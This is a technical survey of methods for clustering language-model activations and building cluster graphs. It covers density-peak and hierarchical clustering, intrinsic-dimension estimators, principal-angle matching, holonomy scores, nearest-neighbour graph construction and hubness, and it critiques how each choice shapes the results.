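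In one application to sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, HDBSCAN classed over 90% of the features as noise at every layer. For GPT-2 Small, it placed about 35% of the features in clusters at one layer and fewer at every other layer. Some of the few clusters it found were very clear, such as one that held features for northern, southern and the other compass directions. But the points being clustered were features, which are fixed directions that the autoencoder learned, rather than activations. Training may well push these directions apart, so we can't infer from this result how much of the activation space is clumped.

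Density-peak clustering looks for places where points are more crowded than anywhere nearby. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, applied it to activations from the last token of 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the density around each activation from the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour and the intrinsic dimension of the data.
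2. Treat each local maximum of the density as a peak.
3. Give every other activation the label of its nearest neighbour with higher density.
4. Merge two peaks unless the dip between them is statistically significant.

Z sets how significant the dip must be. With Z = 0 every local maximum counts, and a higher Z merges more of them. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, each from the layer whose clusters best matched the subjects. The ARI here compares the clusters with the subjects, not with another clustering.

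| Model and prompt | Z = 0 | Z = 1.6 (default) | Z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples before the question | 110 clusters, ARI 0.72 | 77 clusters, ARI 0.82 | 57 clusters, ARI 0.81 |
| No examples | 70 clusters, ARI 0.28 | 34 clusters, ARI 0.15 | 13 clusters, ARI 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned model, no examples | 69 clusters, ARI 0.35 | 34 clusters, ARI 0.23 | 17 clusters, ARI 0.05 |

Z plays much the same role as C. From the lowest setting of Z to the highest, the number of clusters falls by almost half with five examples and by more than four-fifths without examples. The 57 clusters at Z = 4 do not match the 57 subjects one to one, since several subjects have two clusters and others share one.

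The contrast between the rows is much more robust than the number of clusters. At every Z, the clusters match the subjects far better when the prompt includes examples. This may not reflect what the model has understood. The examples come from a set with only five per subject, so prompts on the same subject probably contain the same five questions, and that alone could make their activations similar.

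Density also becomes hard to estimate in many dimensions. Doimo and colleagues cite a limit of about 15 to 20 dimensions, and most of the layers they studied have an intrinsic dimension below 16. For ordinary text in Gemma and Llama, rough power-law fits gave values between 21 and 28. This suggests that density-peak clustering may be less reliable on ordinary text than on exam questions.

### Keeping several scales

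A researcher can also avoid choosing a single C by using hierarchical clustering, which arranges the clusters in a tree, with broad ones near the top and narrow ones at the bottom. The bottom-up version starts with small clusters and repeatedly merges the two most similar. Doimo and colleagues did this with their density peaks, treating two peaks as similar if the dip between them was shallow. With five examples in the prompt, related subjects, such as medicine and biology or physics and chemistry, ended up on the same branch.

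The top-down version splits large clusters. In an analysis of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, k-means first divided a million activations from layer 20 into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. A cluster of nouns split into physical and abstract things, and the physical half then split into objects and spaces. A cluster of verbs split less sensibly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides.

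The advantage over running k-means separately with 64 and 2,048 clusters is that every small cluster lies inside exactly one large one, so the researcher can see which broad group each narrow one belongs to. The ARI isn't suited to comparing nested clusterings. For the six points, merging the left and right pairs gives two clusters that are fully consistent with the original three, yet the ARI between the two clusterings is only 0.44.

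With fixed splits, if a boundary between the first 64 clusters cuts through a natural group, no later split can rejoin the parts. Each of the 64 is also split into 32, whether it holds one repeated word or a wide range of text, so the tree would have 2,048 clusters at the bottom even if the activations had no natural groups.

We can't choose a level by checking whether the clusters are readable, either. In the Qwen analysis, a language model saw two sets of text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters, and had to identify which was which. It was right about 97% of the time. Accuracy was already near-perfect at 64 clusters and improved only slightly at finer levels. The task was made easier by using the snippets closest to each centroid, but on this evidence 64 and 2,048 clusters are both reasonable descriptions of the same layer, even though one gives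 a graph with 64 nodes and the other a graph with 2,048.

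## How many dimensions should each cluster be given?

After clustering, the researcher keeps the first r principal components of each cluster. The natural value for r is the intrinsic dimension m of the data. If r is smaller than m, the flat patch spanned by these components leaves out directions in which the activations really vary. If r is larger, the extra components describe noise or the curvature of the data. But estimates of m depend on the size of the piece of data the researcher examines, and the number of clusters, C, determines that size.

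One way to estimate a cluster's dimension is to count the principal components needed to explain 95% of its variance. For points spread evenly around a circle (m = 1), the count is two if the whole circle is one cluster, because two components explain 50% each. If we cut the circle into equal arcs, the first component explains 84% of the variance with two arcs, 93% with three and 96% with four, so the estimate drops from two to one when C goes from three to four. If noise moves the points slightly off the circle, very short arcs are as wide as they are long, and the count goes back up.

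The number of activations matters too. A cluster of n activations has at most n − 1 components, so the first r must explain at least r/(n − 1) of the variance, whatever the data. With 200,000 activations, the first 32 components of a cluster of average size explain at least 2% of the variance if there are 128 clusters, and at least 16% if there are 1,024. The patches would therefore seem to fit better at the larger C even if the activations had no preferred directions.

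### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Nearest-neighbour methods estimate m without fitting a flat patch. The best known, TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, d₁, and its second-nearest, d₂. If the density is roughly constant at that scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius d₂. In m dimensions, a ball with half the radius has 2^(−m) times the volume, and in general

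P(d₂/d₁ > x) = x^(−m)

Half the points have a ratio d₂/d₁ above 2 if m = 1, above 1.07 if m = 10, and above 1.035 if m = 20. One version of the estimate of m is 1 divided by the average of ln(d₂/d₁).

These methods can be badly wrong in high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested TwoNN and a related method, which uses more neighbours, on data of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased.

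They also proved that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next if each layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, a condition they argue almost all networks meet. Yet the estimates for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B rise in the early layers, so they can't be tracking the true dimension, even allowing for a constant bias.

To choose r, a researcher needs to know how activations vary across a region the size of a cluster. The theorem is of little use for this because it concerns dimension in the limit of ever smaller neighbourhoods. There are only finitely many token strings of a given length, so a layer has finitely many possible activations, and a finite set has dimension zero in that limit. An estimate at the scale of a cluster can still be useful, but it describes the data at that scale and does not measure m.

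Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, showed how much the scale matters. They used GRIDE, which compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 64th and 128th. They took 10,000 activations from Qwen3-8B, each for a noun at the end of a Wikipedia passage, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000.

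With 100 nouns, each activation has 99 others for the same noun. If both neighbours used in the estimate are among those 99, the estimate describes how one noun's activations vary with context, and it was low. If both are further out, it describes how nouns differ from one another, and it was high. The estimates began to rise where the neighbourhood size equalled the number of activations per noun, at every scale tested and in all eight models. This agreement between models is less surprising than it looks, because a neighbourhood larger than that must include other nouns in any model. But the estimates stay low up to that point only because activations for the same noun lie close together, which is a property of the models. This grouping weakened in the last layers, where as few as 20% to 40% of the nearest neighbours were for the same noun in the most varied samples.

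Comparisons of dimension can reverse depending on whether neighbourhoods stay within one word or span several. With neighbourhoods of 128 activations, nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. But the sample had over 2,600 nouns and only about 43 prepositions, so most noun neighbourhoods spanned different words, while many preposition neighbourhoods stayed within one. When Osman and colleagues used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 activations per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

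Something similar probably happens to principal components as C grows. The leading components capture differences between words when a cluster holds many words, and differences between that word's contexts when it holds only one. Cluster width may matter less, because it shrinks so slowly as C grows.

### One r for every cluster

Researchers often give every cluster the same r, such as the 10 directions per region in Shafran and colleagues' mixtures. Recent evidence suggests this is a rough approximation. *Less is More* (2025) used TwoNN to estimate the dimension around each of 60,000 tokens in the last layer of RoBERTa, an older language model, from the token's 128 neighbours. The estimates varied widely from token to token, though some of that variation is noise, since an estimate from 128 points has a standard error of at least about 9%.

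When the researchers trained RoBERTa further on a set of dialogues, the dimension estimates for those dialogues fell by 1.19 standard deviations, while those for Wikipedia and Reddit text moved by 0.1 or less. Noise doesn't explain this difference. The dimension seems to depend on the kind of text, so one value of r is unlikely to suit every cluster.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used principal components instead and found that local dimension differs between tokens. For each token, the researchers took the 1,200 nearest embeddings and counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variance. In examples from GPT2-medium, tokens with a low count tended to have neighbours that were related in meaning. The counts changed when the researchers used 500 or 2,000 neighbours or a threshold of 80% or 90%, but the pattern remained.

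The harm done by a poor choice of r depends on how the clusters are used. In *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write code while trying to leave its other answers unchanged. They divided 4,096 activations from mathematics questions into 32 clusters and kept 16 components in each, although the clusters held different numbers of activations. They then used the clusters to control how much the new training could alter each activation.

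Measuring activations from nearby centroids reduced the change in the model's mathematical output by 38% at the same coding scores. Adding distances and local directions reduced the remaining change by only 4.6%. Most of the reduction in that application came from the centroids, so the local dimension r may not have mattered much. Lin and colleagues suggest, as future work, choosing r separately for each cluster.

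A cluster graph that compares local directions is more sensitive to r. It is also a practical reason to use the same r for every cluster, because no rotation can match, for example, 10 directions in one cluster one to one with 20 in its neighbour.

### Matching the directions of two clusters

Let B_u be the matrix whose r columns are the principal components of cluster u. Each is a unit vector of d numbers, with d = 3,072 for Llama 3.2 3B. B_v is the same for a neighbouring cluster v. Their overlap matrix is

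S = B_vᵀB_u

It has r rows and r columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the cosine of the angle between v's i-th component and u's j-th.

The individual entries of S are hard to interpret because components with similar variance can swap order between samples. The singular value decomposition S = UΣVᵀ avoids this problem. U and V are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and Σ is diagonal. The numbers on its diagonal, the singular values, are the cosines of the principal angles between the patches. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one patch and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If the patches are parallel, every singular value is 1.

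To match directions, the researcher needs a rotation as well as a list of angles. The orthogonal polar factor of S provides one:

polar(S) = UVᵀ

This keeps the pairs of directions from the decomposition and replaces every singular value with 1. The result is the orthogonal matrix closest to S.

Javidnia's shearing score compares two polar factors, P and Q. P is computed from the overlap matrix, so it depends only on the two sets of components. Q is computed from a map, fitted to the overlap set, that takes an activation's coordinates in u's patch to its coordinates in v's. The sign of a PCA component is arbitrary, but reversing it changes P and Q in the same way, so the score does not change.

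### Why weak directions are a problem

Suppose two planes in ordinary space share a line, and the second is tilted around that line by 80° relative to the first. The singular values of S are 1 and cos 80° = 0.174, and the polar factor leaves both directions unchanged. If the tilt is 100°, the second diagonal entry of S is −0.174, and the polar factor reverses the second direction. A change from 89.5° to 90.5° is enough to cause this reversal. Near 90°, no direction in the second plane corresponds to the first plane's second direction, but the polar factor still matches it to one, so a small amount of noise determines whether that direction is reversed.

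There is a general bound on this instability. For two invertible matrices A₁ and A₂ of the same size,

‖polar(A₁) − polar(A₂)‖ ≤ 2‖A₁ − A₂‖ / (σ_min(A₁) + σ_min(A₂))

Here σ_min is the smallest singular value, and ‖·‖ can be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (2019) attributes the bound to a 1995 paper by Li. In words, the polar factor changes by at most the change in the matrix divided by the average of the two matrices' smallest singular values. In the example, the matrix changes by 0.347 and the average is 0.174, so the bound is 2, and the polar factor changes by exactly 2.

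This is why it makes sense to remove edges on which the fitted map shrinks some direction almost to zero, as Javidnia's optional filter does. But that filter protects only Q, because P depends on the smallest singular value of the overlap matrix, which can be tiny even when the fitted map doesn't shrink any direction that much.

A larger r tends to make the problem worse. Later components have less variance, so the sample determines them less precisely, and they are less likely to have a counterpart in the next cluster.

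### Chance overlap and the size of r

Even unrelated patches overlap a little. The squared length of a random unit vector in d dimensions is spread equally, on average, over the d coordinates, so a random r-dimensional patch captures r/d of it. For r = 32 and d = 3,072 this is 1/96, or about 1%. The typical cosine between a direction in one patch and its projection onto the other is the square root of that, about 0.10. The best-matched pair of directions in two random patches has a cosine of about 0.2.

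The overlap expected by chance is proportional to r, so an overlap of 2% is no more than chance at r = 64 but about four times chance at r = 16. The 1% chance level for r = 32 is also probably too low for activations, which don't vary equally in all 3,072 dimensions. If nearly all the variation were spread evenly over 200 dimensions, unrelated patches with r = 32 would overlap by about 16%.

Distances between matrices also grow with r. For orthogonal P and Q, the squared Frobenius distance is 2r minus twice the sum of the diagonal entries of QᵀP. For unrelated matrices that sum averages zero, so the distance is about √(2r), or 5.7 for r = 16 and 8 for r = 32. The largest possible distance is 2√r. Without a correction, keeping more directions would by itself make clusters look more different.

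Javidnia divides the shearing distance by 2√r, so the score runs from 0 to 1 and unrelated matrices score about 0.71 at any r. One edge's score stayed near 0.70 however many activations were used to compute it, perhaps because the two ways of matching its directions agreed about as well as two random rotations would.

The holonomy score uses a different divisor from the shearing score. Javidnia computes holonomy by multiplying the orthogonal matrices on the edges of a closed loop of clusters. If the matches are consistent, the product H is the identity matrix I, which leaves every direction where it started. The score is ‖H − I‖/√(2r). It can reach 1.41, although the paper gives its range as 0 to 1. A random rotation scores about 1, so a holonomy score of 1 represents the same amount of disagreement as a shearing score of 0.71.

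Dividing by √r gives unrelated matrices the same score at every r, but in other cases changing r can still raise or lower the normalised score, even though the model stays the same. If two clusters agree on every direction except one, which is reversed, the distance is 2 whatever r is, so the shearing score falls from 0.25 at r = 16 to 0.18 at r = 32, the two values of r that Javidnia tried. If 16 directions agree perfectly and the researcher adds 16 that match only at random, the score rises from 0 to 0.5.

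### A sensitivity test on image classifiers

*Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested how holonomy depends on the numbers of directions and neighbouring points. The tests used image classifiers rather than language models. These were a small network with 512 units per hidden layer, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), and ResNet-18, trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

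Their loops consist of inputs instead of clusters. They start from a test image and place 12 variations of it in a circle. For each step around the circle, they find the stored activations closest to the step's midpoint, keep the leading directions of that neighbourhood, and fit a rotation. Then they multiply the 12 rotations. By default, they use 128 neighbours and 64 directions for the digits, and 192 and 96 for the photographs.

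In their error analysis, one part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of neighbours n grows. Another part depends on the spread in the discarded directions divided by the spread along the weakest direction kept. Keeping more directions reduces both spreads, so it doesn't always reduce the error. They advise using many more neighbours than directions, although their defaults use only twice as many.

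The sensitivity test used the first hidden layer of the digit network. The table gives the mean holonomy score in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Neighbours | 32 directions | 64 directions | 96 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 8.31 | 6.33 | 6.74 |
| 128 | 6.44 | 5.21 | 5.68 |
| 192 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 4.70 |

The largest of the nine scores is twice the smallest, though Sevetlidis and Pavlidis regard the score as stable because it changes by only a few ten-millionths. All nine are close to zero on a scale that runs to 1. In their appendix, a linear network, which should have no holonomy, scores 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, and a loop that repeats one image scores 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. The main text gives a much lower figure for the linear network, about 10⁻⁸, so it is unclear how much of the table is signal.

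If the algorithm was run as printed, the table probably shows mostly rounding error. Each step fits a rotation between two clouds of activations, but the algorithm sets the two clouds equal. The best rotation from a cloud to itself is no rotation, so in exact arithmetic the score would be zero for any network. The proof that linear networks score zero relies on this equality, which also holds for nonlinear networks.

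One experiment, in which a digit was shifted around a small square, is hard to reconcile with that. A network designed to respond consistently to shifts scored 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, and one without that design scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. This may be because the code differs from the printed algorithm, or because rounding errors are much larger in the second network.

Choosing neighbours separately at the two ends of each step raised the score on the digit network to 0.222. The fitted rotation may be nearly arbitrary, however, because the two clouds of neighbours are then different and nothing links points in one to points in the other. A random rotation of 64 directions would score about 0.25.

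The score's scale also depends on the number of directions kept. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis divide by 2√512, where 512 is the number of units in the layer, but a single step can rotate only the directions kept. One step can therefore score at most 0.25 with 32 directions, 0.35 with 64 and 0.43 with 96.

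## How does the neighbour count shape the graph?

Researchers compare local directions along the edges of the graph, and the neighbour count k determines which pairs of clusters have an edge. Linking each centroid to its k nearest does not fully define the graph, because one centroid can be among another's nearest without the reverse being true. For example, if 20 centroids are close together and one is far away, the distant centroid's nearest neighbours are all in the group, but no centroid in the group has the distant one among its nearest. *How the result of graph clustering methods depends on the construction* (Maier, von Luxburg and Hein, 2011) describes the usual ways to handle this, along with a graph that uses a fixed distance ε instead of k.

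| Graph | Rule for linking centroids u and v | Number of edges | Links per centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | arrow from u to v if v is among u's k nearest | Ck arrows | k out, anything from 0 to C − 1 in |
| Union (or symmetric) | either is among the other's k nearest | Ck/2 to Ck | k to C − 1 |
| Mutual | each is among the other's k nearest | at most Ck/2 | 0 to k |
| Fixed-radius | they are at most ε apart | depends on the data | 0 to C − 1 |

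The three centroids of the six-point example are 4, 6.1 and 6.7 units apart. A radius of 5 gives one edge, 6.5 gives a chain and 7 gives a triangle.

### Edges that follow from arithmetic

Each of the C centroids sends out k arrows. When two centroids choose each other, the union graph merges their two arrows into one edge, and the mutual graph keeps only these pairs. So

(edges in the union graph) + (edges in the mutual graph) = Ck

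Each mutual pair uses two of the Ck arrows, so there are at most Ck/2 mutual pairs, and the union graph has at least Ck/2 edges. It has exactly Ck/2 when the centroids form isolated groups of k + 1. Without ties, it has fewer than Ck edges, because the two closest centroids are each other's nearest neighbours.

With C = 128 and k = 10, the union graph therefore has between 640 and 1,280 edges before any filtering. The exact number depends only on how many pairs of centroids choose each other as neighbours. The number of independent cycles is E − V + P, so there are at least 640 − 128 + 1 = 513. Each piece contains at least one centroid and its 10 neighbours, so there are at most 11 pieces. These bounds hold for any 128 points, so finding hundreds of loops in such a graph is no evidence about the model.

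If the centroids stay fixed, the 10 nearest neighbours of a centroid include its 5 nearest, so every edge at k = 5 also exists at k = 10 in all three nearest-neighbour graphs. Each extra edge either joins two pieces or closes a loop. As k grows, the number of pieces therefore never rises and the number of independent cycles never falls. A sweep over k is less informative than it looks, because a graph that is in one piece at k = 5 must also be in one piece at 10 and 20. When C changes, k-means places the centroids afresh, so none of the old edges need remain.

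Javidnia's main filter preserves this nesting, because the number of activations in an edge's overlap set doesn't depend on k. The filter also limits the number of edges, because each activation has one nearest and one second-nearest centroid and so belongs to only one overlap set. A sample of 200,000 activations can fill at most 781 sets of 256, so the filtered graph has at most 781 edges whatever C and k are. Once the candidate edges include every pair of clusters with a large enough overlap set, raising k adds no edges to the filtered graph.

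### Keeping the graph in one piece

*Connectivity of random k-nearest-neighbour graphs* (Balister, Bollobás and colleagues, 2005) showed that, for n points placed uniformly at random in a square, the probability that the union graph is connected goes to 0 as n grows if k is below 0.3043 ln n, and to 1 if k is above 0.5139 ln n. *A critical constant for the k-nearest neighbour model* (Balister, Bollobás and colleagues, 2007) proved that a single constant multiplying ln n separates the two cases, and *Small components in k-nearest neighbour graphs* (Walters, 2011) lowered the upper bound on that constant to 0.4125.

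The logarithm arises because the graph could break in about n places. A small group is cut off only if at least k + 1 points lie close together with empty space around them. The chance of this at any one place falls roughly as e^(−ak), for some constant a. The expected number of cut-off groups is therefore about n · e^(−ak), which drops below 1 once k exceeds (ln n)/a.

For 128 points, the limits 0.3043 ln n and 0.4125 ln n are about 1.5 and 2.0, and for 32,000 points they are about 3.2 and 4.3. The theorems concern very large n in two dimensions, so these values are only rough guides for a cluster graph. They do show that the required k grows slowly, by only about one neighbour when the number of evenly spread points rises from 64 to 1,024.

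When the data form separate groups, a tight group that is far from the others and has more than k centroids keeps all its links inside. Raising k doesn't join it to anything until k reaches the number of centroids in the group. A group with k centroids or fewer has to link to something outside, however far away that is. Suppose a group has 8 of 128 centroids and k = 10. Each centroid has only 7 others in the group, so at least 3 of its links go outside. If the researcher raises C to 256 but keeps k at 10, and the group now gets 16 centroids, all the links can stay inside and the group may become a separate piece of the graph, even though the activations are the same.

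### Hubs

Each centroid has k outgoing arrows, but the number of incoming arrows can vary greatly. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) calls this number the k-occurrence. It averages exactly k, since every arrow that leaves one centroid arrives at another. In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, have a k-occurrence far above k, and many others have one close to zero.

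They measured this with the skewness of the k-occurrences, which is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few values are very high. For 10,000 points with k = 5 and straight-line distance, the results were:

| Dimensions | Points spread evenly over a cube | Bell-shaped cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 |

To see where hubs come from, write μ for the mean of the data. The squared distance between points x and y is

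‖x − y‖² = ‖x − μ‖² + ‖y − μ‖² − 2(x − μ)·(y − μ)

In three dimensions, with enough data, every y has some other points in nearly the same direction from the mean, and for those points the last term almost cancels the first two. In 100 dimensions this hardly ever happens, so every point is far from every other, and small differences in the first term help determine which points count as near. A point slightly closer to the mean than the rest is therefore more likely to count as near, whichever y is chosen.

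Rescaling every vector to length 1 can remove this advantage. If the mean is near the origin, ‖x − μ‖ is then almost the same for all points. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), rescaling a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud this way reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37. Rescaling may help less when the mean is far from the origin, because vectors of equal length can still differ in their distance from it.

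Real data have milder hubs than random data with the same number of coordinates. Across 50 data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the number of coordinates and the skewness, but they attribute hubs to intrinsic dimension. One data set with 216 coordinates and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 8 had a skewness of 0.83, while another with 72 coordinates and an estimated intrinsic dimension of about 13 had a skewness of 2.26. The values of m fitted to Gemma and Llama are all above 20, which would be high enough for clear hubs.

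Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. From each of three text collections, they took the last-layer activations at the end of 50,000 short passages and found each activation's 10 nearest neighbours. The k-occurrences were highly skewed in every model. The hubs were neighbours of passages they did not resemble in meaning, so Nielsen and colleagues consider them a nuisance and recommend correcting for them before comparing activations by distance.

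Hubs are not always a problem, however. Linking each passage instead to the model's 10 most probable next tokens also produced large hubs, but these were common tokens such as "the" and the comma. On one collection, Pythia's top prediction was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it wasn't. These hubs reflect word frequency, which is useful for predicting the next token.

These experiments used individual points. Centroids may behave differently because they are averages, and because with C = 128 none can have more than 127 incoming arrows. But a cluster of very mixed text probably has a centroid near the overall mean, where hubs tend to form. Its many links would then reflect only the mix of text in the cluster. This is easy to check by listing each centroid's incoming arrows.

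A hub keeps all its links in a union graph and acts as a shortcut between distant parts. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) connects this effect to the small-world property. In a mutual graph, a hub can keep at most k links. Points with no incoming arrows, which *GICDM* (2026) calls antihubs, still have k links in the union graph but are isolated in the mutual one. The share of antihubs rises with dimension in bell-shaped data, so a mutual graph can split into disconnected parts even if the data have no separate groups.

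Radovanović and colleagues add that hubs do not occur in fixed-radius graphs. Some points in these graphs can still have many more links than others, because a point in a dense region has more points within the radius.

### Counting steps along a path

In a union graph, a step is short where centroids are dense and long where they are sparse, so the number of steps between two clusters doesn't reliably measure the distance between them. Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, worked out the consequence for n points drawn at random from a density p in m dimensions.

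A ball of radius R around a point contains about n · p · η · R^m points, where η is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The k nearest neighbours therefore lie within

R ≈ (k / (nηp))^(1/m)

Crossing a short stretch of length ds takes about ds/R steps, which is proportional to p^(1/m) ds. They proved that the number of steps on the shortest path, suitably rescaled, converges to the smallest total of p^(1/m) ds over all routes between the two points. The theorem requires many points and a k that grows slightly faster than ln n but much more slowly than n.

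Paths therefore take more steps per unit of length through dense regions. In two dimensions, a region nine times as dense takes three times as many steps, so the shortest path goes around it if the detour is less than three times as long. This is the opposite of what is useful in most applications, since two points in the same dense region should usually count as close. In the paper's experiment, Isomap, a method that flattens curved data using path lengths, badly distorted the data when run on an unweighted graph. The paper also shows how to choose edge weights, based on edge length, so that the limiting distance depends on density in a chosen way.

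Density should distort distances less in a cluster graph. K-means makes the density of centroids proportional to p^(m/(m+2)), where p is the density of activations, so by the same argument the number of steps per unit of length is proportional to p^(1/(m+2)). For m = 21, crossing a region with ten times the density of activations takes about 11% more steps over the same length. With 128 centroids and k = 10, most paths have only a few steps, so rounding to whole steps probably distorts distances more than density does.

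A fixed-radius graph avoids the problem in the limit. *From random walks to distances on unweighted graphs* (2015) uses a more general result in which each stretch of a route contributes its length divided by the local length of a link. If all links have the same maximum length, the number of steps is proportional to the ordinary distance along the route.

### The same criterion on different graphs

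Researchers also divide graphs into groups, by looking for parts with many links inside and few between them. Maier and colleagues asked whether the answer depends on how the researcher built the graph. One criterion they studied is the normalised cut. For a division into parts A and B, it is

NCut = cut(A, B) × (1/vol(A) + 1/vol(B))

The cut is the number of edges between A and B, and the volume of a part is the total number of links of its points. The best division has the lowest NCut. They calculated what the cut and the volumes approach, apart from constant factors, as the number of points grows:

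| Quantity | Nearest-neighbour graph | Fixed-radius graph |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | p^(1−1/m), added up along the boundary | p², added up along the boundary |
| Volume of a part | p, added up over the part | p², added up over the part |

In the nearest-neighbour graph, every point has about k links, so the volume is proportional to the number of points. In the fixed-radius graph, a point's number of links is proportional to the density p around it, so the volume gains another factor of p. The formulas for the cut come from multiplying the density of points near the boundary by the number of links per point and the length of a link.

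On a line, where m = 1, the cut in a nearest-neighbour graph doesn't depend on the density p. NCut therefore depends only on the volumes of the two parts, and is lowest when both have the same number of points. This puts the best boundary at the median, even if the density is much lower elsewhere.

They tested this on samples of 2,000 points from a mixture of three bell-shaped groups, dividing each sample in two with spectral clustering, a standard method for finding a low NCut. In the two-dimensional example, they compared a union graph with k = 150 to a fixed-radius graph whose radius was the average distance to the 150th neighbour. Across samples, divisions from the same graph type differed on an average of at most about 0.5% of the points, while divisions from different graph types differed on 49%, because the middle group went with the left-hand group in one and the right-hand group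 in the other. In a one-dimensional example, divisions from different graph types differed on 35% of the points. The results were stable over a range of values for k and the radius.

A researcher who drew new samples but always built the same type of graph would have found the division almost perfectly stable, with no sign that the choice of graph determined it. The problem also persists in high dimensions, because as m grows, the cut in the nearest-neighbour graph approaches p rather than p².

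The theorems give the same limit for directed, union and mutual graphs, so the choice among the three matters less for NCut when there are many points and k is large. Edge weights can matter more. If they fall off over distances much shorter than the links, distant neighbours contribute almost nothing, so the nearest-neighbour graph has the same limit as the fixed-radius graph.

### Three recent constructions

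*Towards Spectroscopy* builds a union graph with 780,000 nodes, each a token in its context. Each node has a vector with one number per attention head of Pythia-14M, a very small model. The number measures how the head responds when that token becomes slightly more common in the training data. The paper standardises these vectors and weights the edges with a function that adapts to the local density. The function's scale is smaller where links are short and larger where they are long, so distant neighbours in sparse regions keep some weight. The graph therefore probably behaves more like an ordinary nearest-neighbour graph than a fixed-scale graph would.

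They then look for sets of nodes with low conductance, which is roughly the share of a set's links that lead out of it, and find 510 clusters. The choice of k limits how small a pattern this method can find. In an unweighted union graph with k = 30, each node in a set of 10 has at most 9 links inside the set and at least 21 outside, so the conductance is at least 70% however distinctive the pattern is. Weighting the links softens this limit but doesn't obviously remove it. To support the clusters, the paper reports that they stay coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and that half of them match features from sparse autoencoders. These checks vary the model and the method of analysis, but not k.

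In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) build a graph whose nodes are the coordinates of the activation vector, which they call units. They correlate the units' values over 1,000 text samples and keep each unit's 20 strongest correlations, positive or negative. They then divide the graph with a community-detection method called Leiden, which gives between 6 and 87 communities per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B.

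Fixing the number of links per unit gives every unit neighbours, even one that is unrelated to all the others. With 1,000 samples, the correlation between two unrelated units typically differs from zero by about 0.03. Among 4,095 of these correlations, the 20 strongest would all be about 0.09 or more. The number of communities also depends on a resolution setting, which Fernando and Guitchounts set to 0.001. At the same resolution, more positive links per unit would tend to produce larger communities, so the range of 6 to 87 communities applies to this combination of neighbour count and resolution.

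Their main analysis uses 20 links throughout, and an appendix compares the community-detection method with alternatives. They varied the layer, the model and the amount of training. In OLMo, the next layer's computation amplified units that bridge several communities more strongly than other units in 0 of 32 layers before training, 14 after partial training and 24 after full pretraining. The number of links stayed the same, so it can't explain the increase by itself, although a different number might change the increase's size.

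*CAESAR* (Bacry, Devaux and Jardin, 2026) chooses k from the data instead. It starts from embeddings, which give one vector for each text or image, and builds a mutual graph using cosine similarity. An item with no mutual neighbours keeps a link to its single nearest neighbour. The method then trains a small network to pull linked items together and push the others apart, and clusters the network's output. On news articles from four categories, these clusters scored 61.5 out of 100 for agreement with the true categories, compared with 33.6 when the original embeddings were clustered in the same way.

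To set k, they compute D(j), the average distance from an item to its j-th nearest neighbour, and choose the j that maximises

D(j + 2) − 2D(j + 1) + D(j)

This is large where the distances suddenly start to grow faster, as they would when neighbourhoods run out of nearby items and begin to include items from another group. The rule should work well if the groups are clearly separated and similar in size. If their sizes differ, the jumps happen at different values of j, and averaging makes them less distinct.

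On evenly spread data, D(j) grows roughly as j^(1/m). For m above 1, the curve flattens steadily, so the expression is negative everywhere and closest to zero at the largest j. The rule then gives either the largest neighbour count the researcher tried or a value determined by noise. Bacry and colleagues tested four strengths of the push between unlinked items, a second image encoder, and versions of the method with parts removed, but they used the same rule for k throughout.

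## Which graph statistics can be compared across settings?

Most graph statistics depend on how many nodes and edges the graph has. Changing C or k changes these numbers, so a statistic can rise or fall even if nothing else about the graph changes. Comparisons between two models have the same problem if one model produces larger graphs.

As before, V is the number of nodes, E the number of edges and P the number of separate pieces. The mean degree, z = 2E/V, is the average number of edges at each node. Before any filtering, V equals C, and z lies between k and 2k in a union graph.

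### Edges, pieces and loops

The number of independent cycles can be written in terms of the mean degree:

E − V + P = V(z/2 − 1) + P

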